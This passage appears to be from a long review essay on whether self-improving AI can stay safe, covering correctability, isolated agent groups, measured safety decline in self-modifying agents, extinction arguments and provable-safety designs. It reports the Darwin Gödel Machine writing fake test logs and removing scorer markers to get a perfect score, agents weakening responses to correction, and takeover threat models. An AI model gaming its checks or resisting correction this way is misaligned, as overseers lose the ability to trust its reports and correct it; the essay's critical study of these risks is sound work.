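However, the examples must all come from the same unchanging source, which is unlikely if the AI's own actions change the world. The agent must also be unable to weaken the gate. Wang, Dorchen and Jin note that any system guarding the gate would need protection too, and they do not claim to have fully solved this problem.

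### Can people still correct the agent?

In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that an agent beyond the learnability boundary may stop responding properly to human correction. They call an agent "teachable" if it can still absorb new human information after any self-modification it is allowed to make.

People can supply only a limited number of corrections, and an agent with a large capacity can treat each one as an isolated exception. Suppose the pump predicts that the dose is safe for everyone, and doctors report that five patients of very different weights reacted badly. A polynomial of degree 10 can predict "unsafe" in a tiny interval around each of the five weights and "safe" everywhere else, so the pump can fit every correction without learning anything about other patients.

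Wang, Dorchen and Jin also suggest that if corrections reduce an agent's utility, it may modify itself so that they have less effect. Eventually, further feedback might not be able to restore its ability to learn from people.

The paper proves the learnability theorem but presents this loss of correctability as a hypothesis. The theorem shows that a given number of examples is too few in some cases. It does not show that an agent will respond to corrections in the narrowest possible way or try to make itself harder to teach.

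Learnability also does not guarantee that people can correct an agent. An agent that deletes every rule except the one it currently uses still counts as learnable, because the definition compares it only with the best rule still available to it. But no correction can change its behaviour. Wang, Dorchen and Jin include this kind of narrowing among the dangers, and a limit on capacity does not prevent it. They therefore propose that the gate also reject any change that makes the agent respond too weakly to test corrections.

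Their small experiment provides little evidence for the hypothesis. Two learners trained on the same artificial classification task, the second with more than twice the training budget of the first. They reached 91.7 and 91.5 per cent accuracy. Both then received the same corrections. On new examples of the corrected kind, the first learner's accuracy rose by 0.50 percentage points and the second's by 0.44, with reported spreads of 0.39 and 0.33 points. Both learners used the same family of rules throughout, so the experiment did not test what happens when capacity grows.

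### Groups of AI systems in isolation

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, claim that a group of AI agents cannot keep improving, remain completely isolated and stay safe. They describe the group by the probability P(z) that it produces each possible text z. An ideal distribution, π*(z), gives the probability that each text should have by human standards. Safety then means being close to the ideal, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

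D = the sum, over all texts z, of π*(z) × log[π*(z)/P(z)]

D is zero if the two distributions are identical. It is large if the group rarely produces texts that the ideal would produce often.

In each round, the agents generate N texts, possibly filter them, and train on the rest. The group is isolated if π* has no influence on its next state except through its present state. The argument then uses the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. A photocopy of a photocopy cannot contain more detail about the original than the first photocopy did. In the same way, an isolated group cannot gain information about π*:

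information about π* after the next round ≤ information about π* now

This does not show that safety declines. The inequality allows the information to stay the same forever, for example if the system keeps an exact copy of its original safety rules. Behaviour can also become safer without any new information from humans. For instance, a pump might store the rule "never exceed 10" but break it one time in ten, and then train itself to follow the rule every time.

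The inequality also has a technical problem. It concerns mutual information, which measures how much knowing one uncertain quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If π* is one fixed distribution, as the paper's definition suggests, there is no uncertainty about it to reduce, so the mutual information is zero from the start and cannot fall.

The predicted decline comes from a separate assumption that if a round's sample contains no texts of a certain kind or similar ones, the probability of that kind shrinks by a fixed fraction, apart from a small error term. Suppose that one in 10,000 of a system's texts is a refusal to help a poisoner, and that it trains on 10,000 texts per round. About 37 per cent of the samples will contain no such refusal, which makes refusals less likely in the next round. But others will contain two or three, which may make them more likely. The theorem does not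 compare these gains with the losses. Its corollary is only that isolated groups "typically" become less safe once some safe behaviour is this rare.

The simplest version of the model, which has no filter, can be solved exactly. In each round, the system produces each text with a probability equal to that text's share of the previous sample. On average, no text becomes more or less likely, but a text that is missing from one sample never returns, so variety shrinks until the system repeats a single text forever. The probability that this text is unsafe equals the share of unsafe texts at the start. If that share was 1 per cent, the system has a 99 per cent chance of ending up with a safe text.

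In either case, the system becomes infinitely unsafe by the paper's measure, because it never produces most of the texts in the ideal distribution. A machine that can only output "Please ask a doctor" would count as a complete failure of safety, even though it is useless rather than harmful.

The decline in safety therefore depends on how the system trains and what it already contains, as well as on isolation, which keeps out new human guidance. One of the paper's remedies is a filter with fixed safety rules, and designers could build such rules into the first version without breaking the definition of isolation. A system that replaces its code only with provably equivalent, faster code can also remain isolated without becoming less safe.

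### Measurements in self-modifying systems

Experiments can test whether a theorem's premises hold for a particular system, but they cannot prove the universal claim. Measuring even one system's risk takes many runs. After 20 independent runs without a failure, the risk of failure per run could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

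Shao, Ren and colleagues measured the safety of several systems before and after they modified themselves (*Your Agent May Misevolve*, 2025). Wang, Li and colleagues tested two AI systems that learned in isolation. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues monitored a language model as it revised its own answers (*SAHOO*, 2026). Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a programming agent that rewrites its own code (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025).

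| System | Rounds | Measure | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent (Shao and colleagues) | 3 | Refusals of harmful programming requests | Fell from 99.4% to 54.4% | Same model without the memory |
| AFlow (Shao and colleagues) | 20 | Refusals of harmful programming requests | Fell from 36.3% to 5.6% | Original one-step procedure |
| Absolute-Zero (Shao and colleagues) | 200 training steps | Safe responses to harmful requests | Gradual decline | Same models earlier in training |
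| AgentNet's memory (Shao and colleagues) | 100 | Unsafe responses to 10 test queries | Sudden increase at round 60 | Same agent in earlier rounds |
| Questioner and solver (Wang, Li and colleagues) | 20 | Harmfulness of responses, from 1 to 5 | Rose from 3.6 to 4.1 | Same system in earlier rounds |
| SAHOO (Sahoo and colleagues) | Up to 20 | Difference from the first answer | Averages of 0.32 to 0.35, with a limit of 0.44 | No run without monitoring |
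| Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues) | 80 | Programming tasks solved | Rose from 20% to 50%, with some cheating | Versions without self-improvement or without an archive |

### How systems lost their safeguards

SE-Agent writes down lessons from earlier programming tasks and gives them to its language model as context, without changing the model itself. After three rounds, the success rate of harmful requests had risen from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still well below the original rate.

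AFlow searches for a better sequence of steps for solving a task. The sequence it found produces three solutions independently and combines them into one answer. This looked harmless, but the combining step favoured detailed solutions, so it tended to select the more harmful code when a request was harmful. Adding a safety instruction to this step raised refusals only from 5.6 to 13.1 per cent.

Both systems improved themselves on programming tasks that people had written, so they became less safe without being cut off from human data. Defenders of the isolation argument could reply that these tasks contained no information about which requests to refuse. That is fair, but it means that access to human data is not enough and the feedback also has to cover the relevant safety property.

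The isolated questioner and solver became more harmful, as Wang, Li and colleagues predicted. Both agents used the language model Qwen3-8B, and the solver learned from problems the questioner set. The researchers tested for harm using 50 harmful requests, with added text designed to defeat the model's safeguards. The experiment had no matching system that received human feedback, so it cannot show that isolation caused the increase. The researchers also describe failures on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents invented and joined a religion called "Crustafarianism". These cases are examples of possible failures and do not measure how common they are.

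Absolute-Zero creates its own programming problems and trains on them. Its models gradually became less safe. Shao and colleagues report that safety can decline this way even when the training data contain nothing explicitly harmful. Additional safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, but did not restore it to its original level.

Memory can change an agent's behavior more suddenly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) explains that an agent may store interactions that earned good feedback and use them to guide its responses to similar cases. In the AgentNet experiment, a simulated customer-service agent received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund request. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. Its safety had been stable for dozens of rounds, so a shorter test would have missed the problem.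 A constant risk per modification would describe this agent poorly, because one event changed how it handled later requests.

### Does the monitoring work?

Sahoo and colleagues had Qwen3-8B revise its answers to 189 tasks. Each revision used a new prompt based on an assessment of the previous answer, so this was self-improvement only in a weak sense. Their Goal Drift Index combines differences in meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical distribution between the first and latest answers. The researchers set its limit at 0.44 using a small set of tasks that people had labelled for drift.

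The average quality score rose by 18.3 per cent on programming and 16.8 per cent on mathematics, but by only 3.8 per cent on questions about truthfulness. The truthfulness tasks produced 170 violations of the researchers' rules, including 91 fabrications. Average drift stayed below the limit in all three areas.

These low averages are weak evidence that the monitoring preserved the model's goals. The index measures change, so correcting a wrong answer can raise it, while a new falsehood in the same style may barely affect it. One stopping rule also ended a run when drift exceeded the limit, which helps keep the average low. Sahoo and colleagues expect an unmonitored system to drift more, but they did not test one. The paper also gives conflicting figures, 27.5 and 91.5 per cent, for the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer.

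The paper describes its estimates of future setbacks as bounds that give formal guarantees. But the method predicts the next quality score by fitting a straight line to the earlier ones. If the trend changes suddenly, as it did for the customer-service agent, the estimate can be badly wrong.

### An agent that tampered with its test

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with programming tests. It keeps an archive of earlier agents and selects some of them to write modified versions of themselves. The underlying language model stays fixed. Scores on the tests rose from 20 to 50 per cent, a larger gain than when the original agent made all the modifications or when the system always built on the latest agent.

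*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by the AI company Sakana AI, reports some cheating by the system, which the company helped develop. An agent sometimes wrote a false log showing that it had tested its code and the code had passed. The log then became part of the information the agent worked from, so the agent later treated the tests as real.

The researchers asked the system to fix this problem and scored it on not inventing test results. Many of its solutions helped. But in some cases it removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect invented results, although the instructions forbade this. One version that did so received a perfect score.

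Sakana AI does not give a rate for this behaviour, so the case cannot be used to estimate a risk per modification. It does show how a real system can violate the condition that the gate of Wang, Dorchen and Jin depends on, which is that the agent cannot weaken its own test. The researchers discovered the tampering because they had a record of every change. The agent could alter the markers but did not control the procedure that maintained the archive.

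## The argument that no self-sufficient AI can be kept safe

Researchers caught the Darwin Gödel Machine cheating, but an AI that ran its own mines, power stations and chip factories might have nobody outside it to catch it. The philosopher Forrest Landry argues that such an AI would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for humans, whatever goals it started with. Remmelt Ellen, who organises research programmes in AI safety, has explained the argument to other researchers in essays such as *The Control Problem*. Their argument is the closest of any to an outright claim that every self-improving AI risks becoming unfriendly. It goes further in one respect, because they put the long-run risk close to 100 per cent.

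### Five premises

Ellen calls an AI self-sufficient if it can operate, maintain and produce its own parts without any further help from humans. A company or an economy that had automated every job would qualify. The argument has five premises:

1. A self-sufficient AI keeps changing, because it has to replace worn-out parts and learn new code.
2. Some of these changes have effects that no check inside the system can foresee or detect.
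3. Changed parts become more common if their effects help to preserve them or cause more of them to be made.
4. The conditions that favour machine parts differ from the ones humans need, and eventually displace them.
5. Stopping this process would take more control than any system can have.

The AI would therefore end up killing everyone, even if it set out to protect them. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

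He and Ellen call the process "substrate-needs convergence", the substrate being the material the AI is made of. Unlike the drives that Omohundro described, the process requires no planning. Ellen compares it to *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that breeds in cats. Infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, so cats catch them more easily. The parasite changes the rat's behaviour even though the rat is far more capable.

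The argument covers fewer systems than the universal claim. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts, limits it to machine ecosystems that are fully self-sufficient and persist over time. *The convergent dynamic we missed* also excludes systems made of living cells like ours. The boiler controller falls outside the argument as long as people maintain the boiler. So does a self-sufficient AI that permanently shuts itself down after ten years.

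### Which premises have support?

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, by Will Petillo with editorial help from Ellen, divides the argument into nine steps. Petillo does not say whether he believes the argument and tries only to show that it is plausible.

Premise 1 follows almost directly from the definition of self-sufficiency. For premise 2, Petillo points out that sensors pick up only part of the world and that every model simplifies it. This is hard to dispute, but an undetected effect may be harmless. To support premise 3, he compares the AI to a human body. The immune system suppresses most cells that turn cancerous, but a few survive and can kill the patient. Petillo leaves open whether an AI would be better or worse at this than an immune system.

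Premise 4 has much less support. Petillo considers it uncontroversial that machines and biological life are incompatible, since making chips involves deadly temperatures and chemicals. But people already live near steelworks, whose furnaces also reach deadly temperatures. Ellen accepts that a machine can control temperature and pressure locally. He says its parts would need innumerable other conditions, too many for the AI to control, but he does not show that they would need these conditions everywhere on Earth.

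One reader of *The Control Problem* objected that machines would have the rest of the solar system to work with, and asked why the conclusion was logically necessary. The reply was that the objection concerns what robots decide to do, whereas the argument concerns selection, which nobody decides. That distinction is fair, but unplanned selection does not have to fill every habitable place. Petillo considers whether growth might stop before it destroyed the last pockets of life, and he puts the burden of evidence on anyone who thinks so, but in a proof the burden would be on the person who claims that growth would not stop.

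Petillo says that proving premise 5 is beyond the scope of his post, and several readers identified it as the crux. When one of them asked for the proof, a defender of the argument replied that the reasoning might use an unfamiliar analytical language, and that there was no point in moving to the formal version until people understood the premises. Premise 5 remains an assertion until other people can check the derivation, even though new methods can take years to absorb.

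### How much control is enough?

Ellen describes control as a loop. The AI detects what is happening, models it, simulates the effects, compares them with its goals and corrects any deviation. Every step has limits, and errors at one step carry over to the next.

Petillo illustrates the problem with two physical systems. The atoms of a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so the pressure in a container is easy to predict. But when three bodies orbit one another, a tiny error in measuring their positions can grow exponentially. He suspects that an AI acting on the whole world would face the second kind of problem.

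But unpredictability alone does not make control impossible. Suppose an error doubles every day and a daily correction removes three quarters of it. The error then halves each day, even though nobody could have predicted its course a year ahead. If it doubled every hour instead, it would grow nearly 17-million-fold between corrections, and the same correction could not contain it. Premise 5 is therefore a claim about how fast errors grow relative to how fast they are corrected, and neither Petillo nor Ellen estimates these rates.

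Some safeguards, such as the infusion pump's fixed last line, also work without simulating anything. Ellen could reply that hardware wears out, so a self-sufficient AI would have to keep rebuilding the chip that runs this line. The safeguard would then depend on whether the AI could keep copying the line correctly.

### Can error correction keep up?

Copying can be extremely reliable. Suppose an AI stores several copies of a blueprint and regularly checks them, restoring any that differ from the majority. Between checks, each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted, independently of the others. With three copies, the chance that most are corrupted at a given check is about three in a million. With 11, it is about one in two thousand trillion.

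Each additional pair of copies reduces the risk by a factor of at least 250. The AI could therefore start with three copies and add two more after 100 checks, another two after 10,000, another two after a million and so on. The chance of ever restoring the wrong version would then stay below 0.05 per cent, however long the AI ran. So random decay of stored information is not enough to establish premise 5.

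The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, that the checking program works, and that the original blueprint is right. In the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a defender of the argument accepts that error correction works well for individual bits, but asks how anyone could define all the possible errors in a large neural network or an automated economy. This is a better objection, because a self-improving AI changes its blueprints on purpose, and comparing copies cannot show whether the new version is worse than the old one.

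Another participant in that discussion pointed out that people run many complicated systems with very low failure rates, and that a more intelligent operator could maintain more backups. In reply, a defender cited the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight even after two earlier crashes had led to tighter controls. A distracted factory worker may have left out the bolts. The example shows that checks can miss small mistakes, but most flights still land safely. The defender added that engineers usually make a system safer as they learn more about it, whereas an AI that keeps learning would produce new unknowns just as fast. That may be true of some designs, but the defender gave no reason why it must be true of all.

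### Could an AI suppress selection among its parts?

A check does not have to catch every harmful variant to prevent it from spreading. Suppose a variant of some part gets copied 10 per cent more often than the normal version in each generation, and a check removes a fraction d of the variants. The ratio of variants to normal parts then changes in each generation by a factor of:

1.1 × (1 − d)

This is less than 1 if d is more than 1/11, so a check that misses nine out of ten variants in each generation still makes them die out.

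Ellen makes the good reply that error correction removes the variants it can detect, leaving the undetectable ones to spread. If d is zero, even a small advantage is enough for a variant to spread. A variant that gets copied 1 per cent more often could grow from one part in a billion to half of all parts in about 2,080 generations. If the AI replaced its parts every month, this would take roughly 174 years, well within Landry's 500 years.

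The argument works only if every possible design allows variants that no check ever catches, that have a lasting advantage and that harm humans as they spread. Designers would try to prevent this, perhaps by having a central factory make every part from a protected blueprint. A part's success would then have no influence on what the factory made next, so variants could not pass on their advantage. The factory and the way the parts work together could still change, and Landry and Ellen would look for selection there. But they would have to show that it occurs in every such design.

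A participant in the same discussion said that an AI that lost control of its own parts would be an incompetent superintelligence. Petillo agreed in one sense, but said that its incompetence would come from attempting an impossible task, so using its resources better would not help.

Another participant compared the AI to a villager who learns that a werewolf's bite will make him kill his neighbours at the next full moon. If he cares about them, he will act before then. A defender of the argument objected that this comparison assumes the AI stays aligned long enough to act. But in Petillo's version, the AI may start with good goals, and the predicted decline takes a long time. If the argument is sound, a highly capable AI might discover it early and shut itself down.

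### What a finished proof would look like

*The Control Problem* contains no formal reasoning, but it describes the proof Ellen hopes for. The proof would define "control", "general AI" and "stay safe", and state the rules that any such physical system has to obey. It would then assume that some self-sufficient AI stays safe forever, show how much control this requires, and derive a contradiction by showing that no system can have that much.

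Ellen separates two possible conclusions. The first is that nobody can ever soundly guarantee that the risk of human extinction is below some acceptable level. The second is that the probability of extinction approaches 1 over time. He thinks the first is reason enough never to build a self-sufficient AI. Only the second would establish the universal claim for self-sufficient systems, because a system can be friendly without a proof that it is, as certain boiler controllers are.

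Yudkowsky described the task in similar terms in a 2006 passage that *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) quotes. He wrote that an impossibility proof would have to show either that an AI cannot modify itself many times while keeping a knowably stable way of making decisions and a low total risk of failure, or that it cannot knowably tie its decisions to the results its programmers wanted as its picture of the world changes. Because of the word "knowably", such a proof could succeed without showing that any AI is dangerous.

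### The comparison with igniting the atmosphere

Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion could set fire to the Earth's atmosphere, and concluded that it would not. In the LessWrong post *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, the user jeffs asks what would have happened if they had concluded that it would. Governments might have secured all the uranium and punished anyone who enriched it. The post proposes a prize of perhaps $10 million for a proof that AI alignment is impossible, in the hope that it would have a similar effect on governments today.

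The physicists compared two quantities they could calculate: the energy that nuclear reactions in the air would release and the energy that the hot gas would lose. Premise 5 also compares two quantities, stating that the control an AI needs exceeds the control it can have, but nobody has defined a unit for measuring either one.

In the discussion of the post, one participant expected any impossibility proof to resemble the one for the halting problem, and another replied that this would still allow a proof about one particular AI. Even a proof that nobody can be certain about any AI would not stop developers who were 99.9 per cent sure of theirs. The first participant then suggested that self-reference might be the obstacle, and that perhaps no program that understands and can change its own code is guaranteed to keep to any fixed values. The reply described a program that repeatedly alters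 its own code and then changes it back. This program is hardly intelligent, but it is a counterexample if the suggestion is meant to cover all self-modifying programs.

Landry outlined a formal version of his argument in the same discussion, treating the world as one computation that includes the AI. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that no general method can tell whether a program has a simpler equivalent, and Landry adds that most programs are already as simple as possible. He infers that an AI cannot predict the world faster than events unfold, and so cannot protect its goals from the world's influence. In his view, computation that serves no goal is always slightly more efficient than computation that has to serve one, so it eventually prevails.

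Chaitin's theorem is about the length of programs, and a program can be as short as possible and still be easy to predict. For example, everyone knows what the shortest program that keeps a pump's valve shut forever will do. Another participant doubted that most programs are as short as possible, since one can add a useless line to any program. An AI that cannot predict everything may still be able to predict what matters for its goal. The last step, about efficiency, restates premise 3 without proving it.

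### Yampolskiy on control

Yampolskiy also concludes that people cannot fully control advanced AI, but he relies on arguments from many fields rather than on selection. He asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He accepts that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses, but he concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that improves itself.

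He distinguishes four types of control by how a self-driving car might respond when its passenger says "Please stop the car!":

- Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it waits for no order and stops at a gym, because it believes the passenger would benefit from some exercise.

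He also considers merging humans with AI, but expects the human brain to become a bottleneck that the combined system eventually leaves out.

Explicit control fails partly because orders can be paradoxical. The simplest example is "Disobey!", since obeying it means disobeying it, and vice versa. No AI can therefore obey every possible order. This has little to do with danger, though, because a drug pump that receives such an order can ignore it and keep giving the correct dose.

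Yampolskiy argues more broadly that people cannot have both control and safety. If humans stay in control, they may give contradictory or malicious orders, and if the AI takes over, humans are no longer in control. The first problem is a serious practical worry, since a perfectly obedient AI would also obey a poisoner. But designers could build an AI that follows most orders and refuses the harmful ones, which would give people much of what they want from control.

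The second half does not imply unfriendliness either, because an AI under delegated control could still be friendly. Yampolskiy himself writes that losing control to AI does not necessarily endanger humanity's existence. Many people would object to living under such an AI, however kind, and some would say that human interests include being in charge. On that view, delegated control is unfriendly by definition, but an AI that people can overrule would still be possible.

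He also quotes another writer's "theorem" that the global control problem has no solution. In the proof, someone takes an AI already proved safe, removes its safeguards, and distributes the altered program so widely that nobody can recall it. This shows that proving one AI safe does not prevent people from building a dangerous one. It does not support the universal claim, because the proof starts with an AI that is safe.

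### Who has to prove what?

Yampolskiy observes that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable. He thinks researchers should establish this before they invest in solutions, as computer scientists normally do. This is sensible advice, but the absence of a proof does not make the problem unsolvable. Fermat's last theorem was true even though it went unproved for more than 350 years. Yampolskiy also notes that earlier writers who considered AI uncontrollable offered no rigorous proof either.

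Paul Christiano, whom he quotes, thinks that researchers usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove it impossible. Early failures are therefore weak evidence of how hard such a problem is. If the clean form of alignment proved impossible, Christiano would expect a messier problem that took more effort but consisted mostly of fairly easy tasks.

Yudkowsky called it "an enormously strong statement" to say that something cannot be done. Declaring friendly AI impossible is a claim about every approach that people have thought of or ever will, so a single success would refute it. The claim also covers every possible mind, including human ones, and some humans are kind and wish they were kinder. Yet he saw plausible reasons why the task might be beyond human ability, and thought people might well fail to do it in time even if it was possible.

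His later pessimism is about alignment in practice. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin*, he says that alignment is too difficult with current techniques. He would accept a powerful, useful AI with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, so he is not asking for certainty.

An unproved argument can still affect an estimate of risk. Suppose someone gives Landry's argument a 1 per cent chance of being right. If it is right, every self-sufficient AI that keeps running becomes deadly, so this person must assign each one a risk of at least about 1 per cent. When probability expresses ignorance, this amounts to the universal claim for that class of systems, with an ε of about 0.01. But the figure depends on one person's judgement of the argument, and someone who found a fatal flaw in premise 5 would lose this reason to assign any minimum risk.

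## Designs that carry a proof of safety

A single self-improving AI with a small enough risk of becoming unfriendly would refute the universal claim. The Gödel machine was an early candidate, but Löb's theorem makes it hard for such a machine to approve a successor that reasons the same way. More recently, researchers have sought a guarantee of safety by questioning each new version, modelling the world outside the computer, or ranking human control above all other goals.

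### Questioning a more powerful successor

*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) proposes that each generation of AI prove its safety to the one before. The older generation is weaker and may be unable to follow its successor's reasoning, but it can set random challenges that the successor would probably fail if its claim to be safe were false.

Suppose Ann is colour-blind and has two wallets that differ, if at all, only in colour. Ben claims that one is red and the other green. Ann hides the wallets behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks Ben which is which. If his claim is true, he always answers correctly. If the wallets are the same colour, he can only guess, so he answers correctly in all k rounds with probability 2^(−k). That is about one in 1,000 after ten rounds, one in a million after 20 and less than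 one in 10^30 after 100. Ben's intelligence makes no difference, as long as he cannot predict the coin.

These figures are false acceptance rates. Carlson warns that a rate of 2^(−100) does not mean a passing AI has a 2^(−100) chance of being unsafe. If designers submitted only unsafe systems, every system that passed would be unsafe.

The error shrinks this fast because a false claim fails half the challenges. Spot checks on an AI's behaviour are much weaker. If an AI misbehaves in one situation in a million, 20 random checks will miss the problem 99.998 per cent of the time.

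One of Carlson's examples avoids this weakness by translating programs into polynomials. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so comparing them at a random point out of 1,000 will almost certainly reveal a difference. The same idea works for programs that ask a series of yes-or-no questions and never repeat one. Two such programs may give different answers in only one case in a million, but their polynomials differ at two thirds or more of the random points. After 20 random comparisons, the chance of missing the difference is at most one in 3.5 billion. Carlson has the more powerful AI evaluate the polynomials, but a dishonest AI could report equal values. The weaker AI should do the calculation itself, which is quick for programs of this kind.

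An AI could use this test to check that its successor's ethics module behaves the same as a protected reference copy. It would only be comparing two programs, so it would not need to trust the successor's reasoning, and Löb's theorem would not be an obstacle. The total risk of error could also stay bounded over an endless series of successors. If a false claim has a half chance of failing each round, and the AI runs 21 rounds for the first successor, 22 for the second and so on, the chances of accepting a false claim add up to less than one in a million.

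This would refute the claim that every self-improving AI risks becoming unfriendly if "friendly" meant "has the original ethics module". But the module might be wrong, or the rest of the AI might ignore it. Carlson calls the argument across generations a "weak proof" because the field has no precise definition of safety. Carlson also describes the methods as necessary but not sufficient.

Another of Carlson's examples gives each rule of a robot's control system a prime number, and multiplies the numbers of the rules a behaviour uses to represent that behaviour. The rule "Is task ethical?" has the number 31. The arithmetic can show that a behaviour includes this rule, but the rule still needs a definition of "ethical". The product also doesn't show the order of the steps. Carlson considers the order irrelevant to the test, but it matters for safety. A pump that checks the dose before opening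 the valve gets the same number as one that checks it afterwards.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, try to bring the outside world into the proof. Their "guaranteed safe" designs have three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
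- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or gives a limit on the probability that it does not.

In the earlier pump examples, we simply assumed that any rate up to 10 was harmless. Suppose instead that a drug becomes toxic when a patient has more than 100 mg of it in the blood. According to the world model, the body removes at least 10 per cent of the drug every hour. The pump then adds at most 10 mg. If the level is no higher than 100 mg now, then an hour later it is at most:

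0.9 × 100 + 10 = 100

A patient who starts with none of the drug therefore never exceeds 100 mg. The proof covers every planner that might choose the doses, including one that rewrites itself every night, as long as the 10 mg cap stays in place. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise do not require anyone to understand how the AI works inside, because the verifier can check its output.

The world model gives a range for how fast the body removes the drug, without assigning probabilities to the values in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour the same way. A proof can then cover everything a person might do, even though nobody can predict exactly what they will do.

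If the range is wrong, the guarantee fails. A patient with damaged kidneys might remove only 5 per cent of the drug per hour. At 10 mg an hour, the amount in this patient's blood passes 100 mg after 14 hours and eventually approaches 200 mg, even though the proof contains no error. A monitor could prevent this. After five hours, the patient has 45 mg in the blood, but the world model allows at most 41 mg, so the pump could close the valve and call a nurse. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such monitors, along with a backup system that can take over safely.

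They also show how to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most q at each step, a policy that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least:

(1 − q)^n

For a q of one in 10,000, this guarantees at least a 90 per cent chance of safety over 1,000 hours but only 37 per cent over 10,000, though the true chance may be much higher. They suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. This makes each proof easier, but the guarantee over ten periods of 1,000 hours is still 37 per cent unless people use what they learn in each period to improve the model.

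### From guarding AI to guarding software

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run a programme based on these ideas, Safeguarded AI, since mid-2024. ARIA originally planned to fund specialised AI systems that would build the models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said he had dropped this part because general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected, and he thought it would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect systems such as power grids.

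The programme's new director, Nora Ammann, reported in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that it had moved £18 million from training AI to building tools for modelling and verification. The original plan was also to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely, so the programme is concentrating on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

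There is good evidence that verification works for software. In an earlier American military programme, attackers tried to break into real systems, including a helicopter with people on board, and the systems' formally verified components withstood the attacks. But a proof that a firewall is secure does not cover the goals of the AI that wrote the firewall. The current programme is due to end in late 2027, and its aims fall short of proving that a self-improving AI will stay friendly.

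### Ranking human control above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does concern the AI's goals. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In Nayebi's model, the agent can act at once, propose an action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. Its utility function combines five goals, in order of importance:

1. Wait for approval.
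2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid effects that are hard to reverse.
5. Do the task well.

The weights ensure that the task can never outweigh the safety goals. Suppose they are 100, 40, 15, 5 and 1. Waiting scores 1 on the first goal and acting without approval scores −1, so waiting is worth 200 points more. The other four goals together can change the total by at most 77 points, so the agent waits however good its own plan looks. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that, with suitable weights, the best policy satisfies all four safety goals and does the task as well as those goals allow.

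He also proves that an agent can be corrigible without being beneficial, and vice versa. A pump that asks a nurse before each dose is corrigible, but it will give a lethal dose if the nurse approves one. To show that the agent benefits people on average, he has to assume that the human overseer stops it whenever stopping is better.

### Does the guarantee last?

Over many rounds, disobeying now might pay off later. To rule this out, Nayebi assumes that the safety margins are larger than any difference the future could make. This is a much stricter condition than it may seem. Let w be the weight of goal 4 and γ the discount factor. The margin for that goal is less than w. The future can make a difference of more than 8wγ/(1−γ), because each of the first four goals has a weight of at least w and the formula counts the future twice over. The condition therefore requires:

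8γ/(1−γ) < 1, which means that γ < 1/9

The theorem covers only agents that value a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. It does not cover the agents in the boiler example, which valued the later reward at 99 per cent of the immediate one.

If such an agent has learned its goals perfectly and always plans perfectly, the theorem gives a zero probability of violating the safety goals over any fixed number of rounds. But small errors weaken the guarantee very quickly because the agent discounts later failures, as the imperfect optimisers do. With a discount factor of 0.1, the limit on the probability of failure becomes about ten times weaker with each additional round, and after ten rounds it is about 1.1 billion times weaker than after one.

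Nayebi also models a gradual loss of human control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. Even if the agent breaks none of the safety rules, his formula guarantees only that the chance of the meter getting close to 1 within 1,000 rounds is at most about 99.95 per cent. He correctly describes this as below certainty, but it offers hardly any protection.

The agents in the model can create other agents, which brings the theorem closer to self-improvement. But Nayebi requires every new agent to inherit the five goals exactly. The theorem therefore assumes goal stability and does not show how an AI could ensure it when building a more capable successor.

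Nayebi proves that if an attacker can change an agent's goals, no algorithm can tell for every resulting agent whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The proof works like the one with the pump program H, and it also doesn't rule out proofs about particular agents.

For a limited number of steps, he claims that a fast randomised test can decide whether an agent is safe, meaning that its probability of a violation is exactly zero. This claim seems too strong. Suppose an agent fills in the unknowns in a logical formula at random, and commits a violation only if the formula comes out true. A test that could reliably tell whether this ever happens would quickly solve problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Running the agent many times can show that violations are rare, which is weaker than showing that they never happen.

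### From code to the world

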